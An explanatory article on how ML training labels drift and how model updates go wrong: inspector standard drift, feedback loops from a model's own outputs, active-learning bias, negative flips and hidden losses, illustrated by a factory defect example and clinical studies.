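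The participants sometimes added a criterion when they came across a new kind of mistake, and sometimes reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require it only of most names. One of these two twice mentioned having marked an output as bad, against their own opinion, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A consistency check on that person would have looked reassuring, even though the grades no longer matched their opinion.

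Adding criteria usually makes a test more complete, but relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" raises the score of a model that has not changed. The relaxed rule may be what the user needed all along, but someone who has just read many flawed outputs is in a poor position to judge that. The study was qualitative and did not measure whether people ended up with better criteria, but it does give a reason not to make operators finalise every test case before they have seen any output. Operators who later revise a criterion should also regrade the earlier cases, as several participants realised they had to.

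### New rules and old labels

Organisations sometimes change their standards openly, for example when a customer signs a new contract. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) calls the result rule-induced concept shift. The stored record stays the same, but its correct label changes. If a bank that treats payments above 5,000 as suspicious lowers the threshold to 3,000, only the payments between those amounts need a new label.

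Lamaakal's method compares the old rule with the new one and finds the records that the change could affect. It relabels the clear cases automatically and sends the ambiguous ones to a person. In tests on financial, demographic, cybersecurity and network data, it reprocessed 14.7% of the stored records. An update took 179 seconds on average, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining from scratch. It identified 94.6% of the affected records, so about one in 20 of them kept an outdated label.

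How easily old labels can be updated to follow a new rule depends largely on whether a computer can apply that rule to stored data. A factory that has kept only photographs has no recorded scratch lengths to search, so someone has to look at the old scratches again. If nobody does, the training set will mix the two standards. Suppose it contains 120 short scratches labelled "defective" under the old rule, and the inspector adds 120 labelled "sound" under the new one. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the usual penalties are smallest when it gives all 240 a score of about 0.5. Small differences in lighting may then decide which short scratches the system flags.

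### The short scratches

The standard can change without anyone announcing a new rule. Suppose 60 of the factory's 200 daily defects are short scratches, and the inspector at first labels all of them "defective". One busy afternoon the inspector passes a very short one, and the next week a slightly longer one. After a few months the inspector labels all 60 "sound". The inspector then retrains the model on recent photographs and tests it on other recent photographs, labelled by the same person but kept out of training.

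The retrained model flags 126 of the other 140 defective parts and still flags six of the 60 short scratches:

| | By the new standard | By the old standard |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts a day | 140 | 200 |
| Defective parts flagged | 126 | 132 |
| Defective parts missed | 14 | 68 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 66% |

The screen shows a sensitivity of 90%, the same as before the update, but by the old standard the model now misses 68 defective parts a day instead of 20. Keeping the test photographs out of training didn't reveal this, because their labels had shifted in the same way as the training labels.

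The change doesn't show in the false-alarm rate either. If the model still flags 294 of the parts that were sound under the old standard, the six short scratches bring the false alarms to 300 out of 9,860 sound parts, still 3%. Only the number of flagged parts changes, falling from 474 to 426 a day, and an operator who has to recheck them all will probably welcome the drop.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) found a comparable effect in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Between the rounds, they tuned a system to the first ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second. Participants also rated the same human-written idea in both rounds, without knowing it would be repeated. The apparent gain from tuning disappeared once the experimenters corrected for changes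 in the ratings of that idea.

The tuning may still have achieved something. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of ten, which could be due to chance. The experimenters estimated that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to show a real change of mind, so a single repeated item is too noisy to correct anyone's ratings with much confidence. Repeating unchanged items is still a good idea, but a factory should repeat many of them.

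### Policy change or error

These repeated examples are called frozen reference items. The factory sets aside, say, 100 photographs, including 20 of short scratches, and stores their original labels with a date. Every few weeks the software mixes some of them into the inspector's ordinary work without showing those labels. The interval has to be long enough for the inspector to forget the photographs. In studies reviewed by Abercrombie and colleagues, people became less consistent as the interval grew, so a repeat within the same session may mostly test memory.

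The direction of the changes matters more than their number. If the inspector's standard has not changed, each change is about equally likely to go either way. Eight changes from "defective" to "sound" and none in reverse would then happen by chance less than once in a hundred times, counting equally lopsided results in the other direction. With few changes, the test can easily miss a real shift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled examples of a figure of speech in research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. One of them changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, far too few to show drift. Yet on one group of papers, that person's share of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. A factory should therefore also track how often each inspector uses each label, while allowing for changes in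 the parts, which also affect this share.

The same photographs can test the retrained model. If there are enough of them and their mix of defects matches production, the model's sensitivity would be near 66% when scored against the original labels, compared with 90% against the inspector's recent labels. That gap would show that the labeling standard had changed, but not whether the change was justified.

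A shift in how short scratches are labelled is a legitimate change of policy if someone with the authority to decide made it for a stated reason. For example, an engineer might find that scratches under three millimetres never leak, and the customer might agree to accept them. The factory would then relabel its old photographs, keep the original labels for comparison, and expect the model to pass short scratches from then on. The shift is an error if the inspector has started passing short scratches because the recheck queue is long. It is harder to classify if the inspector has noticed that short scratches cause no trouble but hasn't told anyone. The inspector may well be right, but the customer still expects parts that meet the old standard.

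A written definition helps to separate these cases, because each change to it has a date and an author. But Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) note in *Revolt* that writing complete guidelines for labellers is often prohibitive, even for concepts that seem simple, and that people fill the gaps differently. Keeping photographs of borderline parts beside the definition can close some of those gaps. Structured labelling would also help. If short scratches had their own group, the inspector would have to move the whole group from "defective" to "sound" to start accepting them, and would be much more likely to notice doing that than passing scratches one at a time.

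A second labeller can catch problems that a check of one person's consistency would miss. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a scholar who had labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents alone checked 286 pairs of decisions on word sequences that recurred in different rounds. The scholar warned that such a check shows that one person labels consistently, not that someone else would label the same way, and that repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

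Two inspectors can also drift together, especially if they share a workstation and a backlog. Abercrombie et al. suggest comparing how well people agree with each other and how well they reproduce their own earlier labels. If people agree with each other but not with their own earlier labels, everyone's standard may have moved. When people disagree with each other but repeat their own labels, they probably have different standards. The researchers tried to confirm this scheme by having two colleagues sort the texts by the apparent cause of disagreement, but the two often disagreed, and their sorting didn't match the scheme's predictions. The scheme is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask inspectors than for diagnosing why their labels differ.

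None of these checks can show whether short scratches matter, so the factory has to test the parts. It produces 60 a day, so five days' output would give it 300 to leak-test. If none leaked, the true leak rate would very likely be below 1%, and the engineer and the customer could decide whether that was low enough.

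## How a model's own output gets into its next training set

A leak test produces a label that doesn't depend on the model, but few of a factory's labels are like that. On an ordinary day, the inspector rechecks the 474 parts that the model flags, and the software may record the other 9,526 as sound because nobody objected. If that record becomes training data, it creates a feedback loop in which the next model learns partly from the current model's decisions.

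A model's output can affect its next training set in three ways. People may accept a label that the model suggests. The model's prediction may change what happens to a patient or a part, and so what gets recorded. With active learning, the model also chooses which cases people label.

### Accepting the suggested label

Many labelling tools pre-fill the model's answer, so a person only has to confirm it. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of help in a laboratory study of 18 medical graduates and senior medical students. They marked the medical terms in hospital notes and matched each to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts.

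In the first stage, some participants got a list of ten likely concepts whenever they highlighted a term. They searched further only 17% of the time when the list contained the right answer, and more than 80% of the time when the tool had failed to find it. They did worse when the researchers had removed a right answer that the tool would normally have listed. In those cases they searched further 73% of the time and got 53% of the terms right, while the other participants got 76% right. People seem to have learned which answers the tool usually lists. That knowledge can go out of date when someone retrains the tool and it starts making different mistakes.

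In the second stage, the tool also highlighted terms and filled in their concepts before participants read the note. The median participant accepted 17% of the wrong concepts. One accepted 8% and another 58%, and skill in the first stage did not explain the difference. Ten people accepted "persistence" in the sense of mental perseverance for a patient with a persistent cough. Warning flags on uncertain suggestions had no noticeable effect.

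The terms that the tool had not highlighted matter more for retraining. Participants with suggestions marked 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for participants without. The 74% is uncertain because only three people worked without suggestions in this stage, but comparing each person with their own first-stage results showed a difference in the same direction. The participants didn't notice the change. One reported having "made sure to double check" for unmarked terms, but had gone from marking 63% of them to 37%. A model trained on these notes would learn to leave out terms that its predecessor missed.

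Levy and colleagues warned of this loop, and considered suggestions safer when the labels serve a decision directly than when they train another model. Nothing depended on the participants' answers in their study, so people may take more care at work. But if the factory's screen fills in "defective" for every flagged part and the inspector accepts 17% of the wrong suggestions, about 50 of the 294 false alarms a day would enter the record as defects. The estimate of 50 is only a rough guide, because judging a metal part is very different from choosing among 400,000 concepts.

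The design of the screen can make people more compliant. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures taken from company reports. Workers accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they rejected. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, and workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A recheck screen that requires a defect code or comment only when the inspector overrules the model would probably also lead inspectors to accept more errors, and a designer could easily add that requirement without thinking about it.

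*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which built a data set of hate speech in text and images, found little sign of a problem when its annotators labelled 500 new examples without the model's hints. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. If the hints had pulled everyone towards the same answers, agreement should have risen more. But the comparison does not show whether the labels moved towards the model's, and Beck and colleagues caution that agreement can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestions. They also cite earlier evidence that people's unaided errors tend to be random, while errors made after seeing suggestions are more systematic and so harder to average out.

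### When the prediction changes the outcome

A loop can also form when every entry in the record is accurate. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes an intensive-care model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. The doctors trust the prediction and replace treatment with palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure. The patient dies, and the hospital correctly records the death. At the next retraining, the model learns from that record to predict death for more such patients.

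Two years later the same team named this error amplification. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, write the recorded label *ŷ* as follows:

$$\hat y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y=1\\ 1 & \text{if } y=0,\ \text{the model flags the case, and } z=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *y* is the outcome without the model, where 1 means death. The variable *z* equals 1 with probability *p*, the chance that a false alarm comes true because people act on it.

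Both papers report simulations in which the researchers changed the labels on real records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays according to this rule. Most of the experiments set *p* to 1, so that every false alarm was relabeled as a death, a rate no real hospital would approach. The results are useful for understanding how the loop behaves, but much less useful for estimating how large its effect would be.

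In the 2020 simulation without a loop, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated. With the loop, the model that was never updated did better. The amount of older, clean data made a large difference. The false-alarm rate of a model that started with only 100 training examples rose from 5% to 25.4% after 40 new cases. With 1,000 training examples, the rate was still 5.1% after 440 new cases. Updating on only the latest batch was the worst method, and retraining on only the past year was among the worst, although an operator might choose either to keep up with changing conditions.

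The simulation also showed that the AUC (area under the curve), a popular summary score, can fail to reflect the damage. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen other case, so it does not depend on the threshold. In one run by Adam and colleagues, the AUC stayed stable while the false-alarm rate kept rising, because the patients stayed in roughly the same order while more of them rose above the threshold.

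In their 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues tested what slows the loop. Simpler models deteriorated less than deep networks, which can fit wrong labels more closely. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the team kept all the old data, but considerably more if each update discarded the oldest. Human correction helped more than a stricter threshold. The researchers compared two models. One had a 20% false-alarm rate, and people corrected a random half of its false alarms. The other had a 10% rate and no correction. About the same number of errors entered the record at first, but the corrected model deteriorated less. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas people checking at random also catch some errors the model made with high confidence.

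A correct prediction can make the record misleading too. Suppose the model correctly warns that a patient is in danger, and doctors step in and save the patient. The record then shows a patient who had the signs of danger but lived. The review *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* distinguishes this kind of loop, in which successful treatment makes the model's prediction look wrong, from the self-fulfilling kind.

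*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated these prevented deaths using data from 130,000 critical-care admissions. The study was published in a medical journal in October 2023. A mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's summary, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Specificity is the share of negative cases that a model correctly does not flag.

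In one simulation in the preprint, 5% of the model's correct warnings prevented a death. After one retraining, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, a relative loss of about 39%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 56% to 73%. The damage appeared as false alarms because the researchers reset the threshold after each update to keep sensitivity at 90%. Even the uncontaminated model did worse than usual in that period; its specificity averaged 0.60 over all the retrainings. With 5% of warnings effective, the average was 0.48. That relative loss of 20% is probably the better summary, and it is still large for so few changed labels.

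In the simulations, using one model could also degrade another. According to ACP Internist, a new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had previously used a different model to predict kidney injury, since preventing kidney injuries also prevents some deaths. An operator who retrains one model may therefore need to know how other models have affected patient care.

Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid as saying that the findings apply equally outside health care. That is plausible for models that predict the future. If a maintenance model warns that a machine will break down and a technician replaces the bearing, the record shows a worrying vibration followed by no breakdown. The findings apply less well to the factory's camera. Vaid and colleagues point out that an intervention cannot change a past diagnosis,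 and similarly, rechecking a cracked part does not mend the crack. The camera's record goes wrong instead because nobody looks at the parts it passes.

### Evidence from a hospital ward

Field data on this subject are scarce. The best come from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which since October 2020 has used a model called CHARTwatch to warn staff when patients on its medical wards are likely to deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues examined whether retraining CHARTwatch would be safe.

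Researchers surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and checked the patients' charts to see what staff did next. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Later clinical action was more common when clinicians agreed with the alert. Since they neither ignored the model nor always followed it, the blind trust assumed in the earlier simulations looks unrealistic.

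The retraining was again a simulation. The researchers modelled what would happen if alerts prevented 10%, 30% or 50% of the bad outcomes they correctly predicted, and judged the 10% setting closest to what they had observed. For CHARTwatch, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up.

This result is more reassuring than those from Vaid's team, though the two are hard to compare. Colacci and colleagues reported the AUC, which moved much less than the false-alarm rate in the other simulations, so a small change in AUC doesn't show that nurses would get only slightly more false alarms. The result still suggests that a hospital could retrain once without disaster, and that the tenth retraining deserves more suspicion than the first.

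### The factory's shrinking record

In the factory, the loop runs through missed defects. The model catches 180 of the day's 200 defective parts, the inspector confirms them, and the software records the 20 missed ones as sound. The factory then trains the next model on this record. Assume that each retrained model catches 90% of the parts that the previous record called defective, and none of those that the record called sound. If production stays the same, the results are:

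| | Defects a day in the record used for training | Caught a day | Sensitivity on that record | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in use | 200 | 180 | 90% | 90% |
| After one retraining | 180 | 162 | 90% | 81% |
| After two | 162 | 146 | 90% | 73% |
| After three | 146 | 131 | 90% | 66% |

After three retrainings, the factory ships 69 defective parts a day instead of 20. After *k* retrainings, the model catches 200 × 0.9^(*k*+1) defective parts a day.

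The assumption is pessimistic. If all 20 missed parts have the same kind of hairline crack, the next model may catch all 180 others, and the decline would stop there. It continues only if each new model misses further defects. This could happen if the operator follows the common practice of resetting the threshold after each update so that the model catches 90% of the recorded defects. Vaid's team did this in their simulation, and an operator who wants fewer false alarms has good reason to do the same.

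Taori and Hashimoto, in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied systems in which model outputs gradually replace human labels. They found that how a bias grows depends closely on whether the outputs behave like samples from the training data. The factory's record doesn't meet that condition, because a model trained on data with 2% defects produces a record with 1.8% defects.

The record also makes the model that produced it look better than it is. A part can be recorded as defective only if the model in use flagged it, so the model's measured sensitivity on that record is 100%. Adam and colleagues (2020) propose using this effect to test for feedback loops, by comparing measured sensitivity before and after a model goes into use. An unexplained jump is a warning sign of a loop, although most operators would take it as an improvement.

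Keeping the original training photographs slows the loop, but not by much. Suppose the factory's 20,000 original photographs have carefully checked labels and 2% of them show defects, the same share as in production. That makes 400 defects, including about 40 of the kind that the model misses. Each day of automatic recording adds 20 more of that kind, labelled "sound". After two days, defects of that kind have as many wrong labels as right ones, and after a month they have far more wrong ones. An operator who adds 60 photographs by hand does much less damage than software that automatically adds everything the model passed.

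### Examples that the model chose

Active learning gets genuine human labels, but only for the cases that the model selects. Suppose 500 of the day's 10,000 parts have scores near the threshold, and that 214 of the model's 314 errors are among them. The other 100 errors are among the 9,500 parts on which it is confident. A tool asks the inspector to label half of the borderline parts and one in fifty of the others:

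| | Parts | Errors | Parts labelled | Errors found | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 500 | 214 | 250 | 107 | 2 |
| Confident | 9,500 | 100 | 190 | 2 | 50 |

The model is wrong on 109 of the 440 labelled parts, an error rate of about 25%, but its true error rate is 3.1%. An operator who relied on the 25% figure might retrain a good model. Weighting each labelled part by the number of parts it represents corrects the figure. Of the 109 errors, 107 represent 2 parts each and 2 represent 50 parts each, which gives the correct total of 107 × 2 + 2 × 50 = 314 errors.

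Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out this correction for tools that choose examples one after another. Let *N* be the number of cases available, *M* the number labelled, and *q*ₘ the probability with which the tool picked its *m*-th case from those remaining. With ℓₘ as the penalty on that case, their estimate of the average penalty is:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\ell_m,\qquad v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

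If the tool picks cases at random, *q*ₘ is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and every weight is 1. If a case was four times as likely to be picked as it would have been at random, and *N* is much larger than *M*, its weight is about a quarter.

The method works only if every case has some chance of being selected. A tool that always takes the most borderline part gives the confident ones no chance. In the factory, the weighted estimate would then leave out the 100 confident errors and come to 2.1%, which is too low. Any missed defects among those 100 would also be recorded as sound. Farquhar and colleagues suggest an easy fix, which is to have the tool pick a case at random some of the time and follow its usual rule otherwise. The resulting estimate is noisy, because with a weight of 50, one more or one fewer confident error in the sample changes it by half a percentage point.

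It is less clear whether to use the weights in training as well. In the experiments, they improved simple linear models, but neural networks trained with them did about the same or slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to networks' tendency to fit their training examples too closely, which training on unusually hard examples partly offsets. They recommend the correction for measuring a finished model, where it has little downside. The labelled cases used for this measurement must still be held out of training.

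A labeled dataset usually stays in use after the model that chose its examples has been replaced. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) let one model choose training examples and then trained a different model on them. In one test, an LSTM, a type of neural network, learned to tell positive from negative film reviews. Its accuracy was 67.2% with randomly chosen examples, 67.0% with examples it had chosen itself, and 65.1% with the same number chosen by a support vector machine, an older kind of model.

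The pattern was not uniform. On a task of sorting questions by topic, the LSTM did better with the other model's choices than with random ones (72.7% against 71.5%). On a task of finding names in text, actively chosen examples matched or beat random ones whichever model had chosen them. The differences were mostly a point or two, and the models were small by current standards. The study weakens the case for relying on active learning alone, though it doesn't show that active learning is harmful. A factory that expects to replace its inspection software in a few years would benefit from also labelling some randomly chosen examples.

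### Getting independent labels back

An obvious way to break a loop is to leave any case the model may have influenced out of the training data. In both simulation papers by Adam's team, the simplest version of this, dropping every new case the model had flagged, worked best and outperformed several more sophisticated ways of finding the wrong labels.

The same rule would ruin the factory's training set, because it would drop the flagged parts. Those are the ones that the inspector has rechecked, and they include all 180 confirmed defects. The remaining parts would all be labelled "sound", including the 20 missed defects. The factory has to drop the unchecked passed parts instead, but that leaves 474 flagged parts, 38% of them defective, and almost no examples of ordinary sound parts for the model to learn from.

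Exclusion has drawbacks in hospitals as well. Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had triggered an alert but did not deteriorate may help. Some of those patients were probably never in danger, though, and a retrained model needs such cases to learn which alerts were false. In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, excluding patients whose care the model had influenced improved performance but did not fully restore it.

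The factory has a better option, which is to check a sample of the parts that the model passed. Suppose the inspector checks 500 of the 9,526 each day, chosen at random. On average this finds one missed defect a day, which is too few to conclude anything from. Over 20 working days, the inspector would find about 21 defects in 10,000 checks. After one turn of the loop in the table above, the same number of checks would find about 40, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Lawyers do the same when they sample the documents that a classifier has discarded.

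Such a sample measures the problem but barely corrects the record, which still lists 19 of the day's 20 missed defects as sound. To correct it, the factory would stop treating unchecked parts as labelled and train only on the flagged parts and the 500 checked ones, weighting each checked part to represent about 19 passed ones. On average, the data would then represent all 200 defects again. Since weights of this kind did not help neural networks in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the factory should also try training without the weights and compare the results.

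If the inspector knows which parts the model passed, the suggestion problem returns. The software could mix the 500 passed parts with the 474 flagged ones and hide the scores until the inspector has answered. This gives the inspector about twice as many parts to check, so a factory that can't do it every day could do it in the weeks before each retraining. The factory could also sample more heavily from passed parts that scored just below the threshold, provided the other passed parts still have some chance of selection and the software stores the selection probabilities.

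Recording what the model has influenced is useful even when nobody yet knows how to correct for it. Adam and colleagues suggest recording the clinician's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears, for a random fraction of patients. In the factory, the software could do the same with inspectors for 50 flagged parts a day. If inspectors almost never change their answers, the suggestions are doing little harm. If they often switch to the model's answer and later tests show that it was wrong, the software should stop displaying it.

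Vaid's team also wants hospitals to record which predictions staff acted on, because without that record nobody can tell which patients to exclude from the training data. When the team added this information as a model input, the model relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. The record is therefore more useful for assembling training data than as an input.

When a model predicts a future event, no one can find out by inspection what would have happened if no one had acted on the prediction. A factory could ignore a few randomly chosen maintenance warnings on machines that are cheap to repair, and see which machines break down. A hospital cannot do that with patients, but it can keep the data from before the model went into use. It can also follow the advice of Vaid's team and simulate its updating plan on its own records before anyone retrains the model.

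## How an update can lose performance unnoticed

Retraining can make the model miss more defects even when everyone at the factory applies the same standard, every photograph has the right label, and none of the labels come from the model. Most of the figures on the operator's screen can improve at the same time. This is silent degradation, a loss of performance that the operator can't see from those figures.

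### Twice as many missed defects

The model in use is 96.86% accurate, slightly worse than the 98% of a model that never flags anything. Suppose the operator, tired of rechecking sound parts, adds several hundred correctly labelled photographs of them and retrains the model:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts caught | 180 | 160 |
| Defective parts missed | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 294 | 98 |
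| Accuracy | 96.86% | 98.62% |
| Precision | 38% | 62% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |

Accuracy, precision and F1 all rise, but the factory now ships 40 defective parts a day instead of 20. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so 196 fewer false alarms easily outweigh 20 more missed defects. The factory saves money only if a missed defect costs less than 9.8 times as much as a false alarm. Rechecking a sound part takes perhaps a minute, and a part that leaks in a customer's machine usually costs far more than ten minutes' work.

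The operator's experience is also misleading, because the recheck pile shrinks from 474 parts to 258 while the missed defects leave the building among 9,742 passed parts. An inspector who checked 100 randomly chosen passed parts a day would have found a defect about every five days before the update and about every two and a half days after it. The inspector would need a month or two to tell that difference from chance.

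### Negative flips

The fall from 180 to 160 understates how much has changed. Suppose the old model had caught only 150 of the 160 defects that the new one catches:

| | New model catches | New model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model caught | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Old model missed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The 30 defects that only the old model caught are negative flips, and the 10 that only the new model catches are positive flips. The positive flips show that retraining did more than raise the threshold for flagging a defect, because a higher threshold with the same scores would catch nothing that the old model had missed.

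Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of flips by all cases, whereas Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide it by the cases that the old model got right. If the 98 remaining false alarms were all false alarms before, the factory has 30 flips among 10,000 parts, 9,686 of which the old model got right. The two rates are then 0.30% and 0.31%, and either would look harmless. Among the 180 defects that the old model caught, however, the rate is 17%. Sound parts far outnumber defects, so a rate that includes both is a poor measure of performance on defects.

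Flips happen because training minimises average error, so an update can lose a particular correct answer as long as it gains more elsewhere. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), flips are most likely when an update adds classes, and if the margins are small, a slight shift in the boundary between classes can undo even confident correct answers. An inspector who adds a class for scratches is probably taking a bigger risk than one who adds photographs to existing classes.

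Collecting more labels doesn't reliably reduce negative flips. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, retrained image classifiers over many rounds of active learning, and accuracy rose as the labels accumulated. The negative flip rate fell on a data set with 10 classes but rose on one with 100. It also rose on a set of 15 classes where the researchers made seven classes rare in training but the most common in the test. That mismatch probably exaggerates the problem compared with a factory, where defects are rare in both.

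One idea from their method suits a factory well, which is that a part can flip only if the two versions disagree about it, and finding the disagreements takes no labels. In the factory, the old and new models disagree on 236 parts a day. The old model flagged 226 of these and the new one passes them, including all 30 lost defects. An inspector who checked those 226 parts would find a defect in about one of every eight, compared with one in 244 among all the parts that the new model passes. This works only if the factory can still run the old model, and it cannot reveal the 10 defects that both versions miss.

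Language models also get some questions wrong that they answered correctly before their developers updated them. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one case, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the new one named the howler monkey. The old versions solved between 43 and 125 of 164 short programming problems, depending on the model, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of the problems the old versions had solved.

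The researchers also looked for signs that could predict a flip. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, the difference between the two versions' probabilities was more often useful. No sign worked for every task, so an operator cannot rely on the software to mark the answers an update has made wrong.

### Trust learned from the old model

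The 30 flips can do more harm than their number suggests if people have stopped looking for that kind of defect. An inspector who has watched the model catch every dent for a year has good reason to concentrate on cracks. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested what happens when an update makes what users have learned about a model out of date.

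In one experiment, online workers played a game set on an assembly line. They saw a series of box-like objects, and an AI partner called Marvin labelled each as defective or not. A worker who accepted the label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. The worker could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label also earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

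After 75 of the 150 objects, some workers got a Marvin that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These workers did better than people whose Marvin stayed the same. For another group, the update introduced new kinds of errors. These workers did worse than people with the old Marvin, even though their Marvin was more accurate, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

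The payments help explain this. Someone who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn 3.2 cents an object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Accepting one wrong answer from Marvin costs 16 cents, which cancels the gain from 80 objects. The loss would be smaller in a workplace where mistakes have smaller penalties. The workers also couldn't judge the objects for themselves, because the game assigned the right answers at random, whereas an inspector can check an object for dents.

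The game was also easier than a factory because the workers saw the result of every decision at once and could adjust. An inspector gets no such feedback about passed parts and may keep trusting the model to detect dents until a customer complains. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

Bansal and colleagues borrowed the term "backward compatible" from software engineering, where it describes an update that still works with older programs. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. The factory's update scores 99.7% overall, so this score also needs to be calculated separately for defects.

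Ordinary retraining can produce much lower compatibility scores. The researchers trained one classifier on 200 examples and a successor on 5,000 to predict reoffending, and did the same for credit risk and deaths in hospital. The successor had a higher AUC on all three tasks, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Few operators multiply their data by 25 in one update, so these scores are probably lower than a factory would get.

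The researchers also changed the training penalty to protect the old model's correct answers. For a case *x* with label *y*, the new penalty is:

$$\ell\big(f_{\text{new}}(x),y\big)\times\big(1+\lambda\,c(x)\big)$$

Here *c*(*x*) is 1 if the old model got the case right and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the protection. With λ at 1, a mistake on a case that the old model got right counts double. In their experiments, some extra compatibility reduced performance only a little, but a high level reduced it more. In the factory, most of the protected cases would be the 9,506 sound parts that the old model passed, so a vendor building this into a tool might do better to protect only defects.

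### Patients who dropped off the list

An update that adds a new kind of data can improve a model's predictions for most cases and worsen them for cases that lack that data. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated such an update with records of 78,475 emergency visits. Their model predicted, three hours after arrival, which patients the hospital would admit. The update added laboratory results, which about 17% of patients did not yet have. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the model without adding a new kind of data.

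The laboratory results raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.802. The 20% of patients with the highest scores, whom staff might review first, included 38.4% of all patients later admitted, compared with 35.9% after ordinary retraining. But this group included only 4.2% of the admitted patients without laboratory results, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. In a typical test set, that meant about 38 of 889 patients instead of 167. Results were similar at a second hospital (4.9% compared with 22.6%).

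Doctors tend to order tests for patients who worry them, so the updated model learned to associate the lack of a test with lower risk. Untested patients are at lower risk on average, and the risk estimates for them improved. The updated model predicted that 26.7% of them would be admitted, compared with 33.9% for the ordinary retrained model, and the hospital admitted 22.7%. But untested patients, including seriously ill ones whom nobody had tested yet, fell behind tested patients on the list.

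The trade could be defensible, since the updated list gained about three admitted patients with test results for each one it lost without them. But the AUC, the total number of patients caught and the average risk estimates all improved, so nobody would have noticed the trade from those measures. When the researchers reserved a share of the list for untested patients, equal to what that group would have had after ordinary retraining, the group's figure returned to 18.7% and the overall figure fell only to 38.1%. A factory could have the same problem if it X-rayed only suspicious parts and then added the X-rays to its training data.

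### Which old data to keep

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared several ways of updating a medical model. They used about 11,300 weeks of data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, drawn from four public data sets. The model, a logistic regression, had to predict weeks with more than three severe episodes of high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours. The researchers divided each data set into six batches by date and simulated a series of updates:

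| Training data | AUC | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier batches | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 |
| Random sample of earlier batches, about the size of one batch | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 |
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 |

Arbitrariness reflects how often models trained on random resamples of the same data disagree about a case. The higher it is, the more a patient's prediction depends on chance. The ranges come from separate analyses by sex, age, and the education and income of the child's caregivers.

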